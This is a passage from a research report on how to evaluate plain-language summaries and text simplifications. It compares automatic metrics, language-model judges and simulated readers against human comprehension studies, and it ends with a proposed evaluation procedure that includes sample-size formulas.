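The numbers are Spearman correlations with the ratings. BERTScore had the highest correlation of the ten measures, but it was still low. BLEU's correlation on VCR was indistinguishable from zero. VCR's explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more good ways to write one, and a single reference covers fewer of them. The same problem arises when a writer chooses what background to give a lay reader.

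Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, likewise found that BERTScore and BLEURT agreed with people better than BLEU and ROUGE did on explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), people rated several qualities separately. BLEU and BERTScore closely followed their ratings of grammar but disagreed with their ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. As with simplifications, when weak systems write the explanations, much of a metric's agreement with people may come from bad grammar.

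The problem persists with newer systems. *Vichara* (2026) describes a system that predicts the outcome of Indian court appeals and explains the prediction. Explanations by Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on most of the automatic metrics, but legal experts preferred those by GPT-4o-mini. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) measured how much readers learned from science news articles. For every automatic metric, the confidence interval for its correlation with learning included zero. Too little data can also produce such an interval, so the result doesn't prove that the metrics are useless, but it gives no reason to rely on them.

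Human raters can also undervalue added explanation if their instructions penalize it. The rating guide in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) puts explanations with elements that "do not appear in the input text" in its lowest band for redundancy. This rule is sensible for explanations of why a model gave a claim a particular label, but raters who applied it to a plain language summary would mark down every definition the writer added.

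### Checking additions against the source

Evaluators who care about accuracy often check the rewrite against its source instead of the references. One common method turns phrases in the rewrite into questions, then compares the answers from the rewrite and the source. For Rewrite C, one question might be "What does the Secretary of State oversee?" The source has no answer, so the phrase counts as unsupported. The false clause about diplomacy would also count as unsupported. A method that tests whether the source logically implies each sentence can't distinguish the two versions either, because the source implies neither.

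Plain language summaries normally add content that is not in the source, so treating all new content as an error, or "hallucination", is reasonable only for ordinary summaries. In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) had people with biomedical degrees label 2,740 sentences from 200 human-written plain language summaries, most of them from Cochrane. The annotators classed 44% of the sentences as elaborations, and 66% of those could not be checked directly against the abstract. A metric that required direct support from the abstract would therefore reject nearly 30% of the sentences, even though You and Guo assume the summaries are accurate.

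Of the 1,213 elaborations, only 82 were definitions and 10 were examples. Another 533 gave background, and 512 described methods or results, perhaps taken from the full review. It was also unclear which sentences counted as elaborations. Two annotators labelled each sentence, and their agreement on this was only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

You and Guo built a metric that first uses a small model, trained on the annotations, to decide whether each sentence restates the abstract or adds to it. The metric checks restatements against the abstract alone. For additions, it also searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

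To test the metric, You and Guo had GPT-4o write a false version of every sentence. They then measured how often the metric scored a true summary above a false one, where 50% is chance.

| Sentences in the summary | Checked against | True summary scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements only | Abstract | 94.8% |
| Elaborations only | Abstract | 72.7% |
| Elaborations only | Abstract, textbooks and StatPearls | 81.0% |

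The search recovers less than half of the gap. In some failures it returned irrelevant passages, and the program took its answer from them. The metric also did much worse on a set of summaries by language models, scoring 66.1%, while an older question-based metric that used only the source scored 86.4%. You and Guo argue that the labels in that set are unreliable, but most evaluators now have to check summaries by language models.

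### Benefits and errors

The direct evidence that added background helps readers comes from Guo and colleagues, who also asked participants whether each summary had added the background needed to improve their understanding. This rating predicted the test score with a coefficient of 0.045, second only to faithfulness among the five qualities rated. A rating one standard deviation higher predicted about one more correct answer for every seven summaries.

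The ranking is uncertain because the interval for background, 0.013 to 0.078, overlaps heavily with those for the other four ratings. Guo and colleagues also didn't test the effect of adding or removing background, so readers who already understood a summary may simply have felt that it gave enough background. Still, an evaluator has more reason to ask about background than to report BLEU, which did not significantly predict the test scores.

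A system that adds content also has more chances to make mistakes. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FactPICO*, had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca each summarise 115 abstracts of medical trials in plain language. Two fifth-year medical students marked the added passages and judged whether they were correct.

| Model | Summaries with a false addition | False additions in total | Change in FKGL from the abstract |
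|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 8 of 115 (7.0%) | 8 | 0.6 grades harder |
| GPT-4 | 36 of 115 (31.3%) | 53 | 2.9 grades easier |
| Llama-2 | 44 of 115 (38.3%) | 57 | 2.9 grades easier |

Alpaca's summaries were the most accurate because they were mostly shortened copies of the abstracts, but they were no easier to read. GPT-4 and Llama-2 rephrased and explained. Some of their additions were what patients need, such as "wisdom teeth" for third molars, or a note that whiplash is an injury from a sudden jerk of the head. Others were dangerous. GPT-4 ended one summary by suggesting a morphine injection for a grandparent with osteoarthritis. Llama-2 stated that the drug raloxifene can help prevent diabetes from weakening bones, but the abstract said only that a study in rats set out to determine whether it does.

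These models date from 2023, but newer ones still make more mistakes in what they add than in what they restate. Chan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and four other models summarize Cochrane abstracts, with and without information about the intended reader. A program checked restated claims against the abstract and added claims against five passages retrieved from PubMed, the index of medical papers. The reader had asked for help with certain terms and topics, and the program also counted how many of these the summary covered.

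| GPT-5.2's summary | Requested help supplied | Restated claims supported | Added claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 33% | 98% | 64% |
| Written from the reader's survey answers | 55% | 95% | 51% |

The personalised summaries met more of the reader's needs, but a larger share of their explanations lacked support. The last column probably overstates errors, since a true statement fails if none of the five passages mentions it. That can't easily explain the drop from 64% to 51% unless personalised explanations are harder to find in PubMed, which may be the case if readers ask about everyday matters that research papers don't discuss.

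An evaluator can't settle this trade-off by counting additions. Rules that exclude the morphine advice, such as rejecting anything absent from the abstract, also exclude "wisdom teeth".

### A score with no reader among its inputs

BLEU and BERTScore compare a candidate text with one or more references, and SARI also uses the source. None of them uses information about the reader, so a text gets the same score whether a child or a cardiologist reads it.

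Let U(x, reader) be how well a particular reader is served by text x. For the Culver sentence, it is plausible that

U(C, newcomer) > U(B, newcomer) and U(B, Iowa voter) > U(C, Iowa voter)

because the voter gains nothing from the explanation and has to read nine more tokens. Any score M that depends only on the texts must put B above C, put C above B or give them the same value. Whichever it does, it is wrong for at least one of these readers. Better embeddings or more references would not change this, since the limitation lies in the inputs.

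The argument holds only if readers disagree about which version is better. If the plainest version were at least as good for everyone, a metric could rank texts without knowing who will read them. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on this question, with 199, 191 and 203 online participants. Each participant read summaries of three scientific papers, each at a different level of difficulty. The hardest used sentences from the paper itself. Participants rated their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 5 and opened each section of a summary by clicking on it.

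In the experiment with summaries by a science writer, people new to a topic rated the simplest version 1.49 points easier to read than the hardest, on a five-point scale. People who knew the topic well found all three versions about equally easy, interesting and valuable. They also left more sections of the simplest version unopened, about 0.7 more out of five. Across the experiments, people skipped the section on the study's limitations most often.

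This only partly supports the argument. The familiar readers didn't prefer the harder text, and August and colleagues didn't test comprehension. Only 26 of the 597 readings in that experiment came from people with a familiarity of 4, and none came from anyone with a 5. But skipping text still mattered for those readers, because someone who skips the limitations of a medical study may trust it too much.

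In their third experiment, August and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain every detail instead of dropping the difficult ones. The simplest versions grew to about 1,000 words, twice the length of the hardest. Only the people least familiar with the topic found them significantly easier. The researchers also counted how many of the original's facts each version kept and compared each version with the original using BERTScore.

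| Version | Facts kept | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty, free to omit details | 81% | 0.957 |
| Simplest, free to omit details | 42% | 0.882 |
| Medium difficulty, told to explain details | 99.8% | 0.926 |
| Simplest, told to explain details | 98% | 0.910 |

BERTScore gave a higher score to a version that lost a fifth of the facts than to two versions that lost almost none. The higher-scoring version had copied many phrases from the original, while the other two had explained them.

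A model asked to write for a particular reader may also fail to do so. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for people with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Other people guessed the intended level of each answer and were right about half the time. For explanations the researchers had picked from the web, the figure was 79%, although that comparison covers only 40 questions. The Flesch readability scores for the three levels overlapped heavily, so they often didn't distinguish answers for graduates from answers for high school students.

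Novices do not always gain the most from an explanation. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in teaching people a strategy for choosing what to test next. In an exploratory analysis, short explanations by experts helped the learners who had done better at the start. An explanation that is too brief for a beginner can be enough for someone who already understands most of the material.

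The experiment by Chan and colleagues suggests that people can understand a text better when it responds to their questions. Fifty laypeople each read three expert-written Cochrane summaries. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on those questions. Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 people, 27 did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. Five of the 13 scored more than one point lower, and in some of their chats the chatbot's replies included speculation or strayed from the main findings.

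Chan and colleagues point out that the two conditions differed in more than personalisation. The chatbot's summaries had a different length and style, and everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped with the chatbot's. Participants had also discussed the abstract with a chatbot before answering, which may account for much of the gain. The ratings don't show whether personalisation improved understanding. People rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, most of all on how well they explained unfamiliar concepts, but individuals' ratings barely correlated with their test scores (at most 0.08 in either direction).

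### Scoring meaning and simplicity separately

Cripwell and colleagues propose reporting one score for meaning and another for simplicity, with neither depending on references. For simplicity, they adapt SLE, a model that estimates a text's reading level on Newsela's scale from 0 (the original article) to 4 (the easiest version). Instead of treating easier as better, they measure the distance from the level that the writer was aiming for:

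error = (1/N) · Σ |SLE(text) − target level|

If the target is 2, a text at level 4 is as wrong as one at level 0, but FKGL would give the level 4 text the better score. The target level adds some information about the reader, although a reading level isn't the same as knowledge of a topic. A lawyer with excellent English may still need a definition of nephritis.

To assess meaning, Cripwell and colleagues run the question-based check in both directions. One version draws questions from the rewrite and looks for answers in the source, which catches unsupported additions. The other draws questions from the source and looks for answers in the rewrite, which catches omissions. The distinction matters for rewrites that add explanation. Rewrite C contains the answers to any question about who ran, when, for which office and with what result, so its explanation does not lower its score in the second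 version. Rewrite A fails the question about the result.

None of the four systems tested on Newsela articles ranked first on both meaning and simplicity. The system that kept the most meaning simplified the least. All four scored higher on meaning than Newsela's professional editors, whose versions came closest to the target levels. A high meaning score can therefore be a sign that a system hasn't simplified the text enough.

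The meaning scores were also unreliable on other texts. Cripwell and colleagues ran the same systems on Wikipedia articles and asked people whether the output paragraphs were consistent with the original and whether they were simpler.

| System | Automatic check for unsupported content (higher is better) | Judged consistent | Judged simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDpara | 3.78 | 63% | 66% |
| LEDpara with a plan | 3.61 | 68% | 76% |
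| PGDyn | 3.28 | 73% | 82% |
| ConBART with a plan | 3.10 | 76% | 76% |

People ranked the systems for consistency in exactly the reverse of the metric's order. LEDpara often deleted whole paragraphs, and a deleted paragraph can't contain an unsupported claim. But the check for omissions didn't match people's order either, and it also put ConBART last. The reversal may be partly chance, since there were only four systems and people judged paragraphs while the metrics scored whole articles. It is still a reason to have people check some of the output before trusting an automatic meaning score.

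Separate scores can show that a rewrite became simpler by losing facts, but neither score rises when the rewrite adds a good explanation. Evaluators of plain language summaries can also check whether the additions are true, as You and Guo do. Combined with the check for omissions, this separates the Culver rewrites in a way that BLEU does not.

| Rewrite | Facts lost from the source | Added claim | BLEU |
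|---|---|---|---|
| A | The victory | None | 91 |
| B | None | None | 51 |
| C | None | True | 24 |
| C, with "manages the state's diplomacy" | None | False | 24 |

The table doesn't decide between Rewrites B and C, because that depends on whether the reader already knows what Iowa's Secretary of State does.

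## Using language models as judges and as stand-in readers

Testing real readers takes weeks and costs money, so evaluators often use a language model instead. As a judge, the model rates a rewrite or picks the better of two. It replaces human raters, so at best it reproduces their ratings, including any faults. As a stand-in reader, the model answers questions from the rewrite, and the evaluator counts the correct answers. Here it replaces people taking a comprehension test, but it may answer correctly for reasons that don't apply to people.

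### Writing the questions and marking the answers

QAEval, the only metric that significantly predicted comprehension in the experiment with GPT-4's summaries, uses a simple stand-in reader. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, describe four steps:

1. A program picks out the short noun phrases in the reference, such as "1998". Each will be the answer to one question.
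2. A model trained on 55,000 question-answer pairs writes a question for each phrase.
3. Another model looks for the answers in the candidate. It returns a few words from the text, or nothing if it finds no answer.
4. The program compares each answer with the original phrase. It either requires an exact match or gives partial credit for shared words, using F1. The score is the average over all the questions.

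Suppose the program draws four questions from Reference 3, "In 1998, Culver ran for Iowa Secretary of State. He won the election."

| Question | Expected answer | Rewrite A | Rewrite B | False version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did Culver run? | 1998 | 1998 | 1998 | 1998 |
| Who ran for Iowa Secretary of State? | Culver | Culver | Culver | Culver |
| What did Culver run for? | Iowa Secretary of State | Correct | Correct | Correct |
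| What did Culver win? | the election | Nothing | the 1998 election | Nothing, or "the election" |

Rewrite A scores 0.75 because it omits the victory. Rewrite B contains every answer, but exact matching rejects "the 1998 election", so it also scores 0.75. Partial credit raises its score to 0.92. The false version should score 0.75, but an answering model might wrongly return "the election" from "He lost the election", which would give the false version full marks.

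Deutsch and colleagues identified the same two weak points, the answering model and the comparison of answers. The choice of questions was less of a problem. On 20 reference summaries, questions about noun phrases covered 91% of the content that experts had marked as important, while questions about names alone covered 57%. When averaged over dozens of summaries per system, QAEval's scores agreed with human ratings as well as those from a method in which experts match the content by hand. On single summaries, QAEval had no clear advantage over other metrics, but they estimated that it would have one if the program could answer questions and mark answers as well as a person. Current models are much better at both tasks than those of 2020.

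*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) works in the opposite direction, generating questions from phrases in the summary and looking for the answers in the source. Suppose the Knicks beat the Rockets in the source but beat the Bucks in the summary. The program generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" and finds "the Rockets" in the source. This hardly matches "the Bucks", so the summary scores 0.20 on that question. A question with no answer in the source scores 0. The program first discards any question it can't answer from the summary itself, since that question is probably faulty. On average, this design scored 14% better than earlier question-based metrics at detecting factual errors in summaries.

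The idea came from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, in which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) reasoned that a faithful summary and its source should yield similar answers to the same questions. *QuestEval* (2021) runs the test in both directions and needs no reference. Fabbri and colleagues object that questions drawn from the source mix up accuracy with the choice of what to include. But when a rewrite has to keep everything, the evaluator needs to find omissions. QAFactEval would give Rewrite A full marks, since everything in it is in the source.

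### Automating the reading test

Agrawal and Carpuat ran the most direct test of a stand-in reader as part of their reading experiment with nine simplification systems. They gave the same questions and paragraphs to UnifiedQA, a model trained on 20 question-answering datasets, and ranked the systems by how often the model answered correctly.

| Score | Correlation with readers, nine systems | Without Keep It Simple |
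|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA's accuracy | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| SARI | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| QAFactEval, exact match | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| QAFactEval, partial credit | 0.13 | −0.25 |

Across all nine systems, UnifiedQA agreed with the readers better than any of the metrics, including SARI. Without the one disastrous system, SARI agreed with them slightly better than UnifiedQA did. With so few systems, the true correlation for UnifiedQA could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96, which is too wide a range to tell which is better. Agrawal and Carpuat also found that UnifiedQA couldn't reliably separate systems whose readers had scored about the same. This is a serious limitation for developers, who usually have to choose between similar systems.

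QAFactEval probably did badly in part because it doesn't penalize deletions. Its questions are generated from the rewrite, so dropping half the paragraph leads to fewer questions rather than more wrong answers.

Deletions may also explain UnifiedQA's success. Since the readers were native speakers, most of the differences between systems probably came from missing or garbled information, which a model can detect too. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can detect that a complete text is too hard. UnifiedQA scored higher on the human simplifications than on the originals, but people did not, so the model and the readers responded differently to simpler language.

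### Prompting a judge

*AutoMetrics* (2025) gives its language-model judge the instructions that people followed when they rated simplified sentences. A score of 100 means that the sentence is fully simplified and fluent and keeps the core meaning, and 25 means that it is no simpler and has lost the meaning. Because the scale combines simplicity, fluency and meaning in one number, no score fits Rewrite A, which is simpler and fluent but omits the main news.

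*DETECT* avoids the problem by giving three separate scores, each averaged over three small models. Even closely related models can disagree, and scores from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model had correlations between 0.51 and 0.87, depending on the quality being judged.

Language model judges agree moderately well with human ratings. In *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), three kinds of prompt gave correlations of 0.43 to 0.73 with human readability judgements on five datasets. Using a finer scale doesn't necessarily help. When the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, 81% of the scores on one dataset took one of only three values, so the judge could hardly rank similar texts.

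Small details of the prompt can also matter. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares the models Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5 with experts on 320 news summaries, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Quality | Gemma-3 | Qwen-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |
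| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |

One possible reason for the negative figures is that the prompt told the judges to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case. Online workers also disagreed with the experts on fluency (−0.39), so the models may not be the only source of the disagreement.

### A panel of models and four lay readers

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond* (Goldsack, Scarton and Lin, 2025) directly compared language-model judges with lay readers. Five language models summarised biomedical articles for the public in two ways. In the first, the prompt asked for a summary suitable for non-experts. In the second, the model answered four questions, such as what background a newcomer would need, as if it were the article's author, and then wrote the summary from the article and the answers.

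For each of the five writing models, four people with no experience in biomedicine chose the more useful summary from each of 20 pairs. A panel of three models (Command R, Haiku and GPT-3.5) did the same. Both groups decided by majority vote. The order of the summaries varied because judges may favour whichever comes first.

| Writing model | Lay readers preferred the two-stage summary | Model panel preferred it |
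|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 40% |
| Mixtral | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65% | 80% |
| DBRX | 70% | 85% |

The panel and the readers favoured the same method for every writing model, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.98. Goldsack and colleagues conclude that the panel is an effective substitute for lay readers.

However, the panel liked the two-stage summaries more than people did in every row. Over all 100 pairs, the panel preferred them 60 times and people did 47 times, so a developer choosing one method for all five models would have chosen differently depending on which group they followed. Chance may account for some of the gap.

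Individual judges also rarely agreed more often than chance would predict. Two lay readers chose the same summary 55% of the time and two models 47%, compared with 50% for coin tosses. For a panel of three models, 47% means that all three agreed on only about 20 of the 100 pairs, fewer than the 25 expected by chance. System-level agreement again differs from item-level agreement, so the panel may help a developer choose a prompt, but its verdict on a single summary is unreliable.

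Adding judges removes only the errors that they don't share. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, point out that models trained on similar data tend to share preferences, for example for long answers or a certain style. In a simplified version of their model, judge j gives text i the score

scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ + cᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where q is the text's true quality, c is the effect of a shared preference and e is the judge's own error. If all three vary equally and independently, one judge's scores have a correlation of 0.58 with true quality, and the average of three judges has 0.65. No number of judges can raise it above 0.71, because averaging leaves c untouched.

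*CARE* tries to separate quality from the other influences that judges share by analysing which judges' scores rise and fall together, and this reduced errors by up to 26.8% on 12 benchmarks. By default it assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence. If the judges all respond most strongly to polished prose, the method could mistake polish for quality. One suggested remedy is a small set of human ratings.

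### Judges and comprehension

Few studies have compared judges' scores with what readers understood, partly because rigorous studies of comprehension are relatively uncommon, as Guidroz and colleagues note. Most validation compares judges with human ratings instead, often very few of them. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025) checks GPT-4o against people on 15 samples, finds substantial agreement and then uses the model to score three whole test sets. If a judge agreed with people on 12 of 15 texts, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

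More ratings wouldn't solve the underlying problem, which is that ratings can be a poor measure of comprehension. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, readers' ratings had almost no correlation with their own test scores, so a judge that reproduced those ratings perfectly would have been just as uninformative about comprehension.

Goldsack and colleagues had lay readers answer four questions about research papers on language processing, using only a summary, and experts marked the answers. On three of the questions, the experts disagreed less often with answers from readers of the two-stage summaries. The model panel also preferred those summaries, in 60% of pairs. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison of two prompts, with four readers and 20 articles.

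*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* reports that leading language models, traditional formulas and commercial systems all predicted adults' reading ease, measured from their eye movements, less well than simple properties of the words did. This was true for both native speakers and second-language readers. Reading ease differs from comprehension, but a judge of simplicity should be able to predict at least one of them.

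### Knowledge that the reader lacks

Suppose one summary reads "The drug lowered the rate of nephritis", and another adds "an inflammation of the kidneys". If a test includes the question "Which organ did the drug protect?", most lay readers of the first version would have to guess. A language model would answer "the kidneys" for both, so its score would not show that the explanation helps lay readers.

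A model may also answer from memory when the text leaves something out. Culver later became governor of Iowa, so a large model has probably read about the 1998 election and might report the victory after reading Rewrite A. One precaution is to ask the questions without any text and discard those the model gets right. Another is to make the model quote the words that support each answer.

Judges may also prefer writing that resembles their own, although the evidence is mixed. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models judged one another's summaries and human ones. The human summaries won 70% to 95% of comparisons, so the judges didn't simply favour model-written text. But the human lead was smaller for coherence and conciseness, where several models matched or slightly beat people. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found no sign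 that GPT-4 favoured its own descriptions of computer code. Using judges from a different developer than the writing model's can reduce the risk, but it won't remove preferences that all the models share.

### Simulating a less knowledgeable reader

One remedy is to tell the model to behave like the intended reader. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) tells a model that it has no college degree, then asks it how clear a hospital discharge note about an ulcer in the duodenum is. *DischargeBench* (2026) describes the reader in much more detail. Its simulated patients with low health literacy misinterpret dosing intervals and nod to hide their confusion.

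Such prompts change what the model writes but may not limit what it can work out. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) argues that a model given a "low-literacy" persona has no difficulty reading a chart and only produces text associated with descriptions of that difficulty. People who can't read a chart rarely write about it, so the training data contains few examples of their mistakes, and the simulated errors may be neater than real ones.

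Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested this on reading comprehension, using about 71,800 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, covering 156 texts and 750 questions. They told six language models to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old would, and added that the pupil might not always be right.

| Test taker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Real pupils | 69% |
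| Random guessing | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% |

The models answered nearly every question correctly, and the more capable ones generally resembled the pupils less. The pupils' scores ranged widely, while the models' scores clustered near the top. On a measure of the difference between two distributions, random guessing was closer to the pupils than any of the models were. Prompting in Norwegian didn't fix the problem. A rewrite that helped real pupils answer many more questions could hardly raise a model's score of 97%.

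Balog and Bakken limited what the model could use. Their simulator extracts a fixed number of statements from the text, to imitate a child's limited working memory, and then answers from those statements alone. This significantly narrowed the gap for several models. However, a lay reader of a medical summary may fail because of an unknown word rather than limited memory. A simulator can answer the same share of questions wrong as real readers do, but for different reasons, and then it doesn't show which words to explain.

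Other tests of simulated learners have had similar results. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 questions from US national school tests for grades 4, 8 and 12. They used a Rasch model to put the language models and the pupils on the same ability scale. Without instructions to imitate a pupil, strong general models beat the average pupil in every grade. Telling the models to answer like an average pupil changed their scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the pupils across both subjects and all grades. Some weak models came close, apparently by accident.

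*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports that none of 18 models was reliable enough to replace people in trying out test questions. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025), most models did worse at mathematics when told to play a weak student, but OpenAI's o1's score stayed at 99.0%.

### A working procedure

These results suggest using models for tasks that don't require a lay reader, mainly finding missing and unsupported facts. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (İlgen and Hattab, 2025) also proposes combining automatic scores with structured feedback from people, and warns against relying on synthetic evaluators alone. That scheme hasn't been tested yet, and the procedure in this report is also a proposal.

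Before seeing any rewrites, someone who knows the subject should list the facts readers need and write a plainly worded question for each. The evaluator then has a model answer the questions twice, once from the source to find faulty questions and once with no text to find those it can answer from memory. Next, the model can check every rewrite for the facts whose questions remain. To flag additions that may be false, the evaluator also checks each rewrite against the source and reliable reference works. Judges can rate simplicity separately, seeing each pair of texts in both orders.

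The number of people needed depends on the decision.

| Decision | Model's job | People's job |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding weak prompts during development | Score every rewrite | Rate about 100 rewrites to check the judge |
| Choosing between two good systems | Check both for missing and false facts | Take a comprehension test on more than 40 passages |
| Publishing thousands of low-risk summaries | Flag doubtful summaries | Read all flagged summaries and a random 60 to 300 of the rest |
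| Publishing a drug leaflet or consent form | Flag problems for the expert | An expert checks every leaflet, and intended readers test it |

The figure of 100 comes from the margin of error. To estimate how often a judge agrees with people, to within a margin d, an evaluator needs about

n = 3.84 · p(1 − p) / d²

rewrites, where p is the expected rate of agreement. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is at most 96. A margin of 5 points takes up to 384. The sample should come from the rewrites that the evaluator actually has to judge, without obviously broken ones to inflate the agreement.

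The comprehension test needs more than 40 passages, the number at which Agrawal and Carpuat's rankings stabilized. With three questions per passage, the earlier sample-size formula gives a minimum of three answers from intended readers to each question for each version to detect a rise from 70% to 80% correct, and about nine to detect a rise from 75% to 80%.

Editors can use the random sample of unflagged summaries to estimate how many serious errors the model misses. If they find none in n summaries, the error rate among all unflagged summaries is probably below 3/n. Suppose a publisher has 5,000 summaries and the model flags 600. If editors read 60 of the other 4,400 and find no serious errors, up to 5%, or 220 summaries, could still contain one. Reading 300 without finding one lowers the limit to 1%, or 44 summaries.

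The evaluator has to repeat these checks after any change to the writing model, the judge, the prompt or the intended readers. BERTScore almost stopped agreeing with human judgments when GPT-4 replaced an older system, and a language-model judge could have the same problem.
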